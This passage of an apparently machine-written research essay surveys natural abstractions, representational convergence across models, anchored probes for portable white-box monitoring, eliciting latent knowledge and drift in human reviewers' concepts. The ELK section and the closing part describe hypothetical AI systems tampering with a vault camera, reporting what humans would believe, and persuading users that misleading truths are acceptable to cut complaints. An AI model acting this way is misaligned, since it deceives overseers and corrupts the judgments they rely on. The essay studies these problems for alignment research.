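- They divide the observations into these two parts in the same way.
- Each agent's latent makes the parts independent in that agent's own model.

Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" follows from the first result, because Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant. The "only if" holds because Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since the parts are independent given either one of them. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be recoverable from either part. If both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other.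 Small errors in mediation and redundancy cause only small errors in translation.

If an AI system is updated, Alice could be the old model and Bob the new one. De Blanc's method searches for the best map between two models, whereas this theorem gives conditions under which an accurate map must exist. The map may be complicated, so a frozen probe could still fail to read the concept. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the system's values will follow the map.

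*Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests using natural latents to study neural networks. If some directions in a network's activations met both conditions for the rolls of a die, those activations would contain nearly the same information as a person's concept of the die's bias. But in the online discussion of the 2025 paper, one of its authors warned that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models is probably confused about the theory.

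### Trees, pain, consent and fairness

Wentworth argues that natural abstractions include the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. This is weaker than claiming that people's values are themselves natural abstractions. The two conditions give a rough test for individual concepts.

"Tree" does well on redundancy, because the bark, wood or overall shape is usually enough to identify a tree. The concept has also survived a large change of model. Wentworth points out that when people discovered under the microscope that wood is made of cells, they didn't conclude that the things they had called trees were something else. "Tree" does less well on mediation, because even once we know something is a tree, its needles still predict its cones, so "pine" captures shared information that "tree" leaves out. Apple trees are also genetically closer to strawberries than to pines.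 Using large random groups of trees as the parts, as with dogs, mostly avoids these problems.

For "pain", the parts might be a person's words, facial expression, movements and nerve activity. In a healthy adult who isn't hiding anything, each gives some indication of pain. Mediation requires more detail than whether the person is in pain, because a limp and a hand on the knee are also related through the location of the injury. Redundancy fails in many of the cases that matter most, such as a paralysed patient who can't move or speak, or an animal with an unfamiliar nervous system. One commenter on the 2025 paper noted that people often care about things that typical sensors can't determine. Two models could match on every visible sign of pain and still differ on who is suffering.

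A society's rules about consent could qualify as natural abstractions, even though people invent them. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* argues that laws can qualify because many police officers and courts apply the same law, so an outsider could recover it from any large sample of their decisions. Whether one person consented on one occasion is harder to recover. The wording of a bluff doesn't show what the players agreed beforehand, and hypothetical consent, which Claude's constitution also considers, may leave no trace in anything a person said or did.

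"Fairness" is probably the weakest candidate. People can mean equal shares, shares according to need, or shares according to contribution. If a community settles on one of these meanings, any large sample of its judgments might reveal it, but samples from two communities could reveal different meanings. Fairness may therefore be natural within each community but not across both, like temperature in the two pistons. All communities might share a more abstract concept, such as a division that everyone could accept, but it would leave many actual disputes undecided.

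### Whether interests and culture shape the concepts

Several commenters on Wentworth's 2021 post doubted that the world alone determines which concepts people use. One described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining a third island, which might not exist, and following its position relative to the stars. Some anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge. The navigators had the same kind of brain as outsiders and sailed the same sea, but outsiders struggled to understand their concepts. Another commenter thought "justice" was less likely than "tree" to be a natural abstraction, because it may depend on human social instincts with a long and accidental history.

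Wentworth agrees that interests affect which concepts people use. For example, people on a tropical island may never need a concept of snow. But he expects the available concepts to form a roughly discrete set, from which interests only select. Two people might define snow slightly differently, but he doesn't expect their intuitive concepts to differ by arbitrarily small amounts. He would say that lawmakers were correcting a poor definition of a concept they already had when they decided that owning land didn't include the right to keep aircraft out of the sky above it.

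This reply is more convincing for physical objects than for values. One commenter pointed out that if a full summary is too large to remember, what someone keeps depends on what they care about. Wentworth answered that people can refer to a summary without knowing its contents, as they can talk about the typical DNA of trees. That works when something in the world determines the contents, but for fairness, people's interests may partly determine them.

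Even if Wentworth is right that natural concepts should survive a better model of the same world, a value could still shift. An updated system might select a different concept from the same set. Changes in the world can also alter the set. If manufacturers built enough vehicles halfway between minivans and pickup trucks, the two clusters could merge.

### Neighbouring concepts

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, explain why convergence isn't enough without discreteness. One system might track a gear's rotation speed and temperature separately, while another might track only a weighted sum of the two. Changing the weights smoothly would give an endless family of slightly different concepts. They also describe Charlie Steiner's worry that there may be too many similar natural abstractions for the idea to help with alignment.

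*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if more learning algorithms tend to learn it and if efficient models of the world represent it more simply. AI systems should therefore mostly end up using the most natural concept in each group of similar ones.

This helps only if the most natural concept is also the one people value. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* observed that "good" and "seems good but is actually bad" could both be natural abstractions. If a system had learned to pursue whatever seems good, the theorem would help preserve that target too.

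### When the models make different predictions

The theorem requires the old and new models to make the same predictions, which retraining usually changes. They only have to agree on X₁ and X₂, so a theory that improves on Newton's can still meet this condition for falling apples and other things that Newton's theory already predicted well. But in the discussion of the 2025 paper, one of the authors acknowledged that even small differences between the models' predictions can break the guarantee, unlike small errors in the other two conditions. A version of the theory based on the lengths of computer programs avoids this problem.

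Developers could look for parts of the world that the old and new models predict equally well. For deception, these might include how listeners react to plain lies. But if an update teaches the system that misleading truths leave listeners with false beliefs, the two models will make different predictions about those listeners. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the old concept of deception has a counterpart in the new model that covers them.

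## Whether models' representations converge enough to anchor values

Wentworth's theory gives reasons to expect different systems to learn the same concepts. Other researchers have looked for this convergence by comparing the activations of separately trained networks. If networks learn similar representations, a developer might be able to store a value in a form that also works for the next model.

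*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for convergence. It proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects on a cave wall. In the analogy, photographs and captions are both shadows of the same world.

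Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that could do more tasks had more similar representations. They also found that the better a language model predicted text, the more closely its representations matched those of image models. They suggest that models converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

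### Counting shared neighbours

An image model and a language model describe an item with lists of numbers that have different lengths and meanings, so researchers can't compare the lists directly. They can compare which items each model places close together. For n images with captions, the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) is the set of k items closest to item i in model A, and N_B(i) is the same for model B. Suppose k is 5 and item i is a photograph of a harbour with its caption. The image model's nearest items are numbers 12, 40, 77, 103 and 215, and the language model's are 12, 40, 77, 310 and 598. They share three of the five, so the overlap for this item is 0.6. The score for the two models is the average over all items.

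With 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia and k = 10, the score reached only 0.16. Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, so the match was well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference between the models.

### Similarity that comes from size

Larger models can look more alike just because they are larger. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes, width and depth. Width affects global measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the models' similarities between all pairs of items. A formula in *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives two unrelated representations of 1,024 items an expected CKA of about 0.10 if each has an effective dimension of 100, and 0.39 if each has 400. The chance level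 of neighbour overlap depends only on the number of neighbours compared and the number of items, so width does not affect it.

Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so pairs of deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, while two 40-layer models give 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by random permutation. They shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one, recompute the best score over all pairs of layers, and repeat this many times. The score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed becomes the threshold τ. The calibrated score is

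calibrated = (observed − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. For example, an observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. The models placed the same items near each other, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

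### Which items are related and how far apart they are

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a global measure that ignores exact distances.

It uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Building one starts with every item on its own and repeatedly adds the shortest link that joins two separate groups, until only one group remains. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees, whatever their lengths.

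After calibration, all 204 pairs of models matched better than chance on both neighbours and trees, and both scores generally rose with model size. You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or link less credit if its length differed between the models:

credit = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

D_A and D_B are the lengths after adjusting for each model's overall scale, and τ here sets the strictness.

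| τ | Credit if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Lowering τ had to reduce the scores, because a smaller τ gives less credit for the same mismatch. The rise with model size also flattened, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that relations converge locally and globally, while distances converge much less. They found the same pattern with video and text.

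The models' distances seem to match approximately, but they fail when the test requires a match to within a few per cent. If every shared link differed by the same proportion, keeping 85.6% of the score at τ = 1 would correspond to a difference of about 17%, though this figure is rough because the scores are calibrated.

The tree score is weaker evidence for global convergence than it first seems, because it mostly repeats the local score. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance, but this agreement has no established trend with model size.

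Shi and colleagues also question the correction that had removed the trend toward global convergence. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the best score over all layers changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, though neither figure is precise because they compared only three model sizes. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction after calibration in all four families they tested. Global convergence therefore remains an open question. Even the local trend can depend on how activations are scaled. In the BLOOMZ family, a different scaling method changed the correlation between neighbour overlap and model size from 0.84 to −0.92.

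### Broad categories and fine distinctions

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million items, and neighbour overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a set of 1,024 varied images, a car's nearest neighbours may just be the only other vehicles. In a set with many cars, the nearest neighbour in an image model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make.

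Shi and colleagues point out that part of this fall comes from the measure. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 items but less than a millionth of 15 million, so the larger set tests much finer distinctions. When Koepke and colleagues used the nearest 1% of items at every set size, the overlap stayed stable. Image and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Earlier language models agreed more closely with image models as they improved on reasoning tests, but recent ones did not follow this trend.

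Captions cause a further problem because each mentions only part of a scene. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) used several captions per scene to estimate how much this lowers the measured similarity. With single captions, a text model with 22 million weights matched the image model better than any 7-billion-weight language model. After correction, the small model fell behind the Pythia family on a set of video clips. A model can apparently score higher by being less sensitive to wording, without representing the scene better.

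The comparison between two language models is more relevant to values, and it shows much closer agreement. In Koepke and colleagues' larger sets, pairs of models of the same kind still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. Six language models also ranked the distances between captions within a single category, such as one breed of dog, in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. An updated model should usually be even closer to its predecessor, because it starts from its predecessor's weights.

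Not all similarity between language models comes from learning about the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), models with random weights had a CKA similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Much of the similarity evidently came from the models' common design. Among the trained models, it was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model selects an answer.

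### Storing a value by its distance from examples

If two models arrange cases similarly, a developer could describe a concept by where it lies relative to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. For deception, the anchors might include plain lies, honest answers, misleading truths and bluffs. The description of a new case x is its list of angles to the anchors a₁ to a_m:

r(x) = [angle(x, a₁), angle(x, a₂), …, angle(x, a_m)]

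This list has the same length for every model. It also stays the same if training rotates all the activations, so a probe that reads the angles would still work after a rotation that makes an ordinary frozen probe fail. To use the probe on a new model, the developer runs the anchors through that model once, without collecting new labels.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested this with 300 to 600 anchors. They joined the activations from all of a model's layers into one list before measuring the angles, so they didn't have to decide which layers correspond across models. They fitted a probe to one model, froze it and applied it to another. For the last column below, they chose the probe that had worked best on other models with known labels. The figures are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance level.

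| What the probe predicts | Fitted to the same model | Moved from another model |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer to a general-knowledge question (MMLU) | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| The right answer to a question that invites a common misconception (TruthfulQA) | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Whether a reply is unsafe (BeaverTails) | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Whether a reply is unsafe (Toxic-chat) | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a solution to a mathematics problem will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |

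Ordinary probes moved between two models with equally long activations did no better than chance, so successful transfer depended on the anchors. In a separate test, the anchored probes also held up better than ordinary ones after fine-tuning, which is the situation that matters most for a value that has to survive an update.

The results were worse for some models from families that hadn't been used to choose the probe. On BeaverTails, the AUC was 0.630 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 for GPT-OSS-20B, although these figures are noisy because the newer models rarely gave unsafe replies. On mathematics, a probe moved from other models scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while one fitted to that model scored about 0.785. GPT-OSS-20B therefore represented whether its solution would be correct, but the moved probe couldn't detect this.

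These probes depend on angles, but they could still work if models agree only roughly on distances, because a probe that combines hundreds of angles can average out many small differences. The models here were also all language models reading the same text. As in Duan's tests, the losses were larger when Bakker and Louizos measured how many cases the probes caught at a fixed rate of false alarms.

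Some evidence suggests that a safety-related feature can be moved between models and used to change behaviour. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) reports that safety directions learned in one image generator substantially reduced unsafe images from others. The researchers matched the generators using only safe data.

### Boundaries and contested cases

A small change in distance can move a case across a boundary even if its neighbours stay the same. Suppose a developer's rule treats a statement as deceptive if it is within 55 degrees of a typical lie. In the old model, the car seller's reply about the inspection is 50 degrees from the lie and 70 degrees from a typical honest answer. In the new model, the first angle grows by 17%, to about 58 degrees. The reply is still closer to the lie than to the honest answer, but the rule now classifies it as honest.

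The developer could use the nearest anchor instead of a fixed threshold. That would give the same answer for the car seller in both models, but it wouldn't help with cases almost equally close to two anchors, which people are also likely to find hardest. More anchors near the boundary would help, provided that people agree on how to label them. How well the anchors cover new inputs also seems to matter in practice. When Bakker and Louizos changed both the model and the dataset, probes moved from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat scored only 0.651, and the Toxic-chat conversations were further from the anchors than the original prompts were.

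Most measurements of convergence use photographs, video clips and captions, so they provide little evidence about concepts such as consent or misleading truths. Two models can both represent two dogs as similar and still differ on what counts as consent. Huh and colleagues themselves ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Even between language models, close agreement on captions of dogs doesn't establish that they agree on which true statements are misleading.

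Models may also match people less well on abstract words than on concrete ones. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 people's choices of the odd one out among three German nouns with the distances between the nouns in five older language models. Much of the agreement came from the distinction between concrete words, like "table", and abstract ones, like "justice". A model could therefore separate "justice" from concrete words, as people do, without placing it correctly among other abstract words. The study used only 40 nouns and models as old as GPT-2, so it is a reason to test value words separately, but not evidence that current models get them wrong.

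The direct evidence on moral concepts is more encouraging. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) used short moral stories to find directions in the models' representations for different kinds of moral concern. During pretraining, the models came to separate these concerns much as people's labels do. Broad moral categories may therefore be reasonable anchors for values, though this doesn't show that models agree on the boundaries between them.

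### Agreement among models that learned from the same text

Models can also agree because they have learned the same mistakes. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models reliably grouped words on the same topic, but only one reliably grouped less obvious synonyms. This suggests that the models were similar partly because of which words occur together in their training text. "Honest" and "deceptive" often occur together too, so a model could place them close to each other without having learned how they differ. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection, that a similarity score can't show what two representations are about unless something else fixes their content.

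*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that ten leading models made almost identical choices in 3,000 everyday dilemmas, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, including pairs of American and Chinese models. The 47 people in the study varied much more, though on average models and people ranked the values in a similar order. Models that agree this closely are far from independent checks on one another. If they all misjudge statements that are true but misleading, comparing them won't reveal the error. A developer who checks an updated model only against other models could therefore mistake a shared error for a concept that has survived the update.

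Even an accurate shared concept doesn't determine what a model values, as the charter and profit models showed. Anchors can also preserve the wrong target. If graders approved of every honest anchor and disapproved of every deceptive one, a probe fitted to the anchors could be tracking approval instead of honesty, and moving it to a better model would preserve that mistake.

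## Tying values to human concepts instead of the model's own

Models can share mistakes, so developers need a reference outside them, and people's concepts are the obvious candidate. When developers want a system to avoid deception, they mean roughly what people mean by "deception", and people's judgments can show whether an updated system still applies the concept to the right cases. But someone first has to connect people's concepts with the system's, and people's concepts have to be stable enough to serve as a reference.

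### What a human value refers to

Someone who wants a friend to be happy doesn't just want to believe it or to see the friend smile. They want it to be true, even if they never find out. They also have no opinion about how the friend's molecules should be arranged. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values depend on latent variables in people's own models of the world, such as happiness, trees and other people. A person with such values picks the action a that maximises

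E_H[u(Z) | a]

where Z stands for the latent variables in the person's model H, u is how much the person values them, and E_H is the average that H predicts. A system that wants to help has to find what Z corresponds to in its own model, and there may be nothing. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

De Blanc's agent had a similar problem, but it could inspect both its old and new models. A system helping a person can't inspect the person's model, so it has to rely mostly on what they do and say.

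Wentworth describes how some simple solutions fail. A system could ask people to rank possible worlds from pictures. People would rank worlds low if news photographs showed mass graves, but they wouldn't notice killings that never reached the news, so the system might conclude that people want genocides kept quiet. It could ask people to rank its possible actions instead, but they can't foresee the effects of complicated actions, and some actions don't fit their model of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit a premodern thinker's. Observing people's choices wouldn't reveal that they care about strangers whom those choices never affect.

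A system that plans with a person's model of the world inherits the person's mistakes, but if it plans with its own model, it may have no definition of what the person values. Wentworth thinks many cases are easier than that of someone who values ghosts, because concepts such as "tree" should have counterparts even in very different models. People have also had to deal with learning that something they valued doesn't exist. A system could try to learn how they would want to handle such cases, rather than apply a fixed rule for translating between models.

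### Translating or predicting the answer

Even if a system's model contains what people care about, the system may not report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI's predictor takes a planned series of actions and predicts what a camera will show. People approve plans whose predicted video looks good. But a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce the same video as a plan that keeps the diamond safe.

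To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some form. Developers could therefore add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Training might produce either of two reporters:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's state into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the room.
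- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the predicted video, and gives that answer.

Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer. If people are right in all of these cases, both reporters give the same answers, so they have the same training error. Their answers differ when the tampering is too subtle for people to detect, which is when developers need an honest answer.

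When the labels contain mistakes, training favours the simulator. Suppose people answer 10,000 training questions and get 100 wrong. A perfect translator's answers would differ from 1% of the labels, while the answers of a simulator that reproduces people's mistakes would match all of them.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to collect better data. One person could operate the vault, try to fool onlookers, and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitates the onlookers would get these cases wrong. But a reporter could get them right by reasoning more thoroughly with human concepts, for example by checking every software flaw that a person might have exploited. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, though perhaps not everything the predictor has learned. People could also adopt the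 best available model of the world, but that model might have nothing corresponding to "diamond".

Developers could instead penalise complicated reporters, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor is large and strange enough, translating its state may be even more complicated. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. A simulator could get this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among answers a person would find plausible.

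These failures are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues look for any case in which a method would fail, and they find it plausible that ordinary training would produce a translator, since the predictor has already done much of the necessary computation. They also limit the problem to questions with clear answers, so a complete solution could reveal that the car buyer will end up with a false belief, but people would still have to decide whether the seller's reply counts as deception.

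### Inferring goals from people who see a task differently

A system can also misread people's values by assuming that they understand a situation as it does. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied this in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer infers someone's reward function R from their behaviour ζ. The standard method calculates

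P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R)

and assumes that the person knows how the world works. Rane and colleagues add the person's construal, T̃, which is the simplified version of the task that the person plans with:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

In their example, Alice can get coffee at a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, and she may not realise that she can walk through it. Suppose she goes to the bakery once, when the way there is open, and to the restaurant twice, when the only way to the bakery is through the building. Suppose also that she picks the place she likes less 10% of the time when she thinks she can reach both.

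| Alice's preference | Knows about the building? | Probability of these three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

If all four possibilities are equally likely beforehand, an observer who assumes that Alice knows about the building will be 90% confident that she prefers the restaurant. An observer who considers all four will be 83% confident that she prefers the bakery.

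Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes. When a simulated person preferred a goal but didn't notice the shortcut to it, the standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the joint method inferred the right one. They also asked 100 people to make the same inferences. In this hard case, 70% identified the preference correctly, compared with 98 or 99% in the other three cases. People's inferences correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and 0.757 with the standard method's, though each correlation is based on only four cases.

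They also derive an upper limit on the difference in performance between the two methods, proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. This factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a misunderstanding could reduce performance much more when a system plans far ahead.

The experiment was easier than real life because the researchers knew which feature people might overlook. But the lesson also applies to learning about honesty. A buyer who goes ahead after hearing "It passed inspection last month" may not know they were misled, so the sale doesn't show that they accept it. A system that learned from completed sales without considering what buyers believed could conclude that buyers don't mind being misled.

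### Training models on human similarity judgments

Developers can also try to make a model's concepts more like people's. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, did this for image models, in work that the journal *Nature* later published. Their method, AligNet, has four steps:

1. Take existing data in which people saw three images and picked the odd one out.
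2. Fit a linear map, x′ = Wx + b, to the representations of a large "teacher" model, so that its similarities reproduce people's choices and how uncertain people were.
3. Group a much larger set of photographs by the teacher's new representations. Draw two images from one group and a third from another, and record the probability the teacher gives to each possible answer.
4. Fine-tune other "student" models to match these probabilities, with a penalty for moving their weights far from the originals.

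With the teacher, the researchers can extend a small amount of human data to as many new comparisons as they want. To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. The table shows how often the models chose the same image as most people. Random guessing would match the majority a third of the time.

| Type of comparison | Before AligNet | After AligNet | How often one person matched the majority |
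|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At a category's boundary | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains were on broad categories. One model had placed lizards near plants and fruit, apparently because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds, and after training it placed them near other animals. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On broad comparisons, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

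Human-like concepts also made the models more robust. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests where the models had only one labelled example per class, and rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on natural photographs that tend to fool image models. Models trained in different ways also came to represent images more similarly, which might make it easier to move a concept from one model to another using anchors.

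This is good evidence that people's judgments can reorganise a model's concepts without making it less capable. But developers would still need to test whether the new organisation survives later training. Muttenthaler and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparisons ignore context, which matters for cases such as bluffing.

### Moral judgments in language models

Recent tests of language models suggest that matching people on moral concepts will be harder. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares how people and models respond to added details in moral dilemmas. One dilemma is whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform to prevent harm. Spelling out the consequences shifted people's preferences moderately but completely reversed those of some models. Mentioning "sleepless nights and anxiety" also completely reversed the preferences of models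 from the GPT-4 and Claude series. A model can therefore agree with people about which considerations matter and still give one of them far too much weight.

Models' moral verdicts can also change when a case is reworded in ways that add little or nothing of moral importance. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), telling a story from a different perspective flipped more than a fifth of the verdicts from four models. Edits designed to push the verdict one way or the other flipped only about 9 to 12%. A developer who tests an updated model with one wording of each case could mistake this instability for a changed concept.

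Comparing verdicts alone can also miss changes. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) tested five model families with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning changed the verdict in 1 to 9% of scenarios, but in every family it changed the model's stated ethical framework more often. For GPT-5.5, the verdict changed in 6% of scenarios and the stated framework in 11%. Each majority verdict came from only three answers, so some of the changes may be noise.

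Tying values to human concepts also requires choosing whose concepts to use. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* checks its moral directions against English text, and warns that the directions may reflect annotators' cultural biases and may not transfer to other moral systems.

### How people's concepts move

Even one group's concepts can shift within an hour. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue. Students who saw a constant mix didn't change.

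The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or offered $10 to the five most consistent. The students' concept of a threat also widened as threatening faces became rare, and they more often saw neutral faces as threats. When blue dots became more common, the students' concept of blue narrowed.

In the last of the seven studies, 84 students reviewed 240 research proposals. For some students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. Those students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that was described as a remedy for itching but would make them itch.

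As an AI system improves, its reviewers' concept of deception could drift in the same way. Suppose 1,000 answers include 300 plain lies and 100 borderline cases, and reviewers flag all the lies and 30 of the borderline cases. After more training, there are only 30 lies, but reviewers now flag 60 of the 100 borderline cases. Lies have fallen by 90%, while flagged answers have fallen by 73%, from 330 to 90. If developers train on the new labels, the system's concept of deception will widen too, without anyone having decided to widen it.

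A model that learns from the same stream of cases may drift in the opposite direction from people. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) trained a very small neural network on sequences in which one category became rare. When they tested it on an uneven mix, it correctly identified nearly all members of the common category but only 61% of those in the rare one. Large language models may behave differently. Albrecht and Spektor note that people's drift depends on the subject, since other researchers found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's.

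Giving reviewers feedback may not keep their concepts steady either. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes an experiment in which people categorised coloured dots. They became less likely to put ambiguous dots in the rare category when they were told after each answer whether they were right, and more likely to do so when they got no feedback.

### Freezing, following or deferring

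Developers who tie a model's values to human concepts could keep using today's concepts, follow the concepts as they change, or defer to people case by case. These options lead to different results, depending on the situation.

| Situation | Freeze | Follow | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers call more answers deceptive because plain lies have become rare | The boundary stays where it was | The boundary widens | The answers depend on what reviewers have seen lately |
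| Heart surgery makes the old definition of death wrong | The system keeps the old definition | The system adopts the new one | People can correct each case |
| A company invents semi-sentient teddy bears | Existing judgments may not cover them | There is nothing to follow until opinions form | People have to decide at once |

Freezing a concept can preserve moral mistakes as well as outdated definitions. If engineers in an honour culture had frozen their concept of honour, their machines might still treat revenge for an insult as honourable. The best reply is that some concepts should stay fixed. Levari and colleagues point out that what counts as ripe fruit should depend on the other fruit available, but what counts as a felony or a tumour shouldn't depend on how many others there are. People could still revise a frozen concept deliberately, as they amend laws. Instructions and payments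 didn't keep the students in Levari's study consistent, so developers would need to store labelled cases instead of relying on reviewers' memories. Someone would also have to decide which concepts to freeze, and stored cases give little guidance about situations unlike any of them.

Tying a system's values to human concepts has a more serious problem than accidental drift, because a widely used system can influence the concepts it follows. If training rewards a system for receiving fewer complaints about deception, it can improve its score by being more honest or by persuading users that misleading truths are acceptable. Developers could have the system follow only the changes that people still endorse once they know what caused them. To investigate the cause of a change, they could show reviewers old cases again, mixed with the original share of plain lies. If the reviewers' judgments return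 to what they were, the change probably happened because lies had become rare. If not, the reviewers may have learned something, or the system may have influenced them. Comparing them with people who haven't used the system could help separate these two explanations, but such people may become hard to find.

If the system defers to people, developers don't have to settle a concept's boundary in advance. Armstrong's procedure for extending concepts does this when candidate extensions disagree. But people can judge only what they understand about a case, so they would approve the plan that replaces the diamond with a fake. They also can't review every decision. Developers could have the system ask people only about decisions that are important or hard to reverse, and explain the relevant facts first. The explanation would help if the system's reporter is a direct translator. If the reporter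 is a human simulator, the explanation will only repeat what people would have believed anyway, and they will approve the plan with more confidence.
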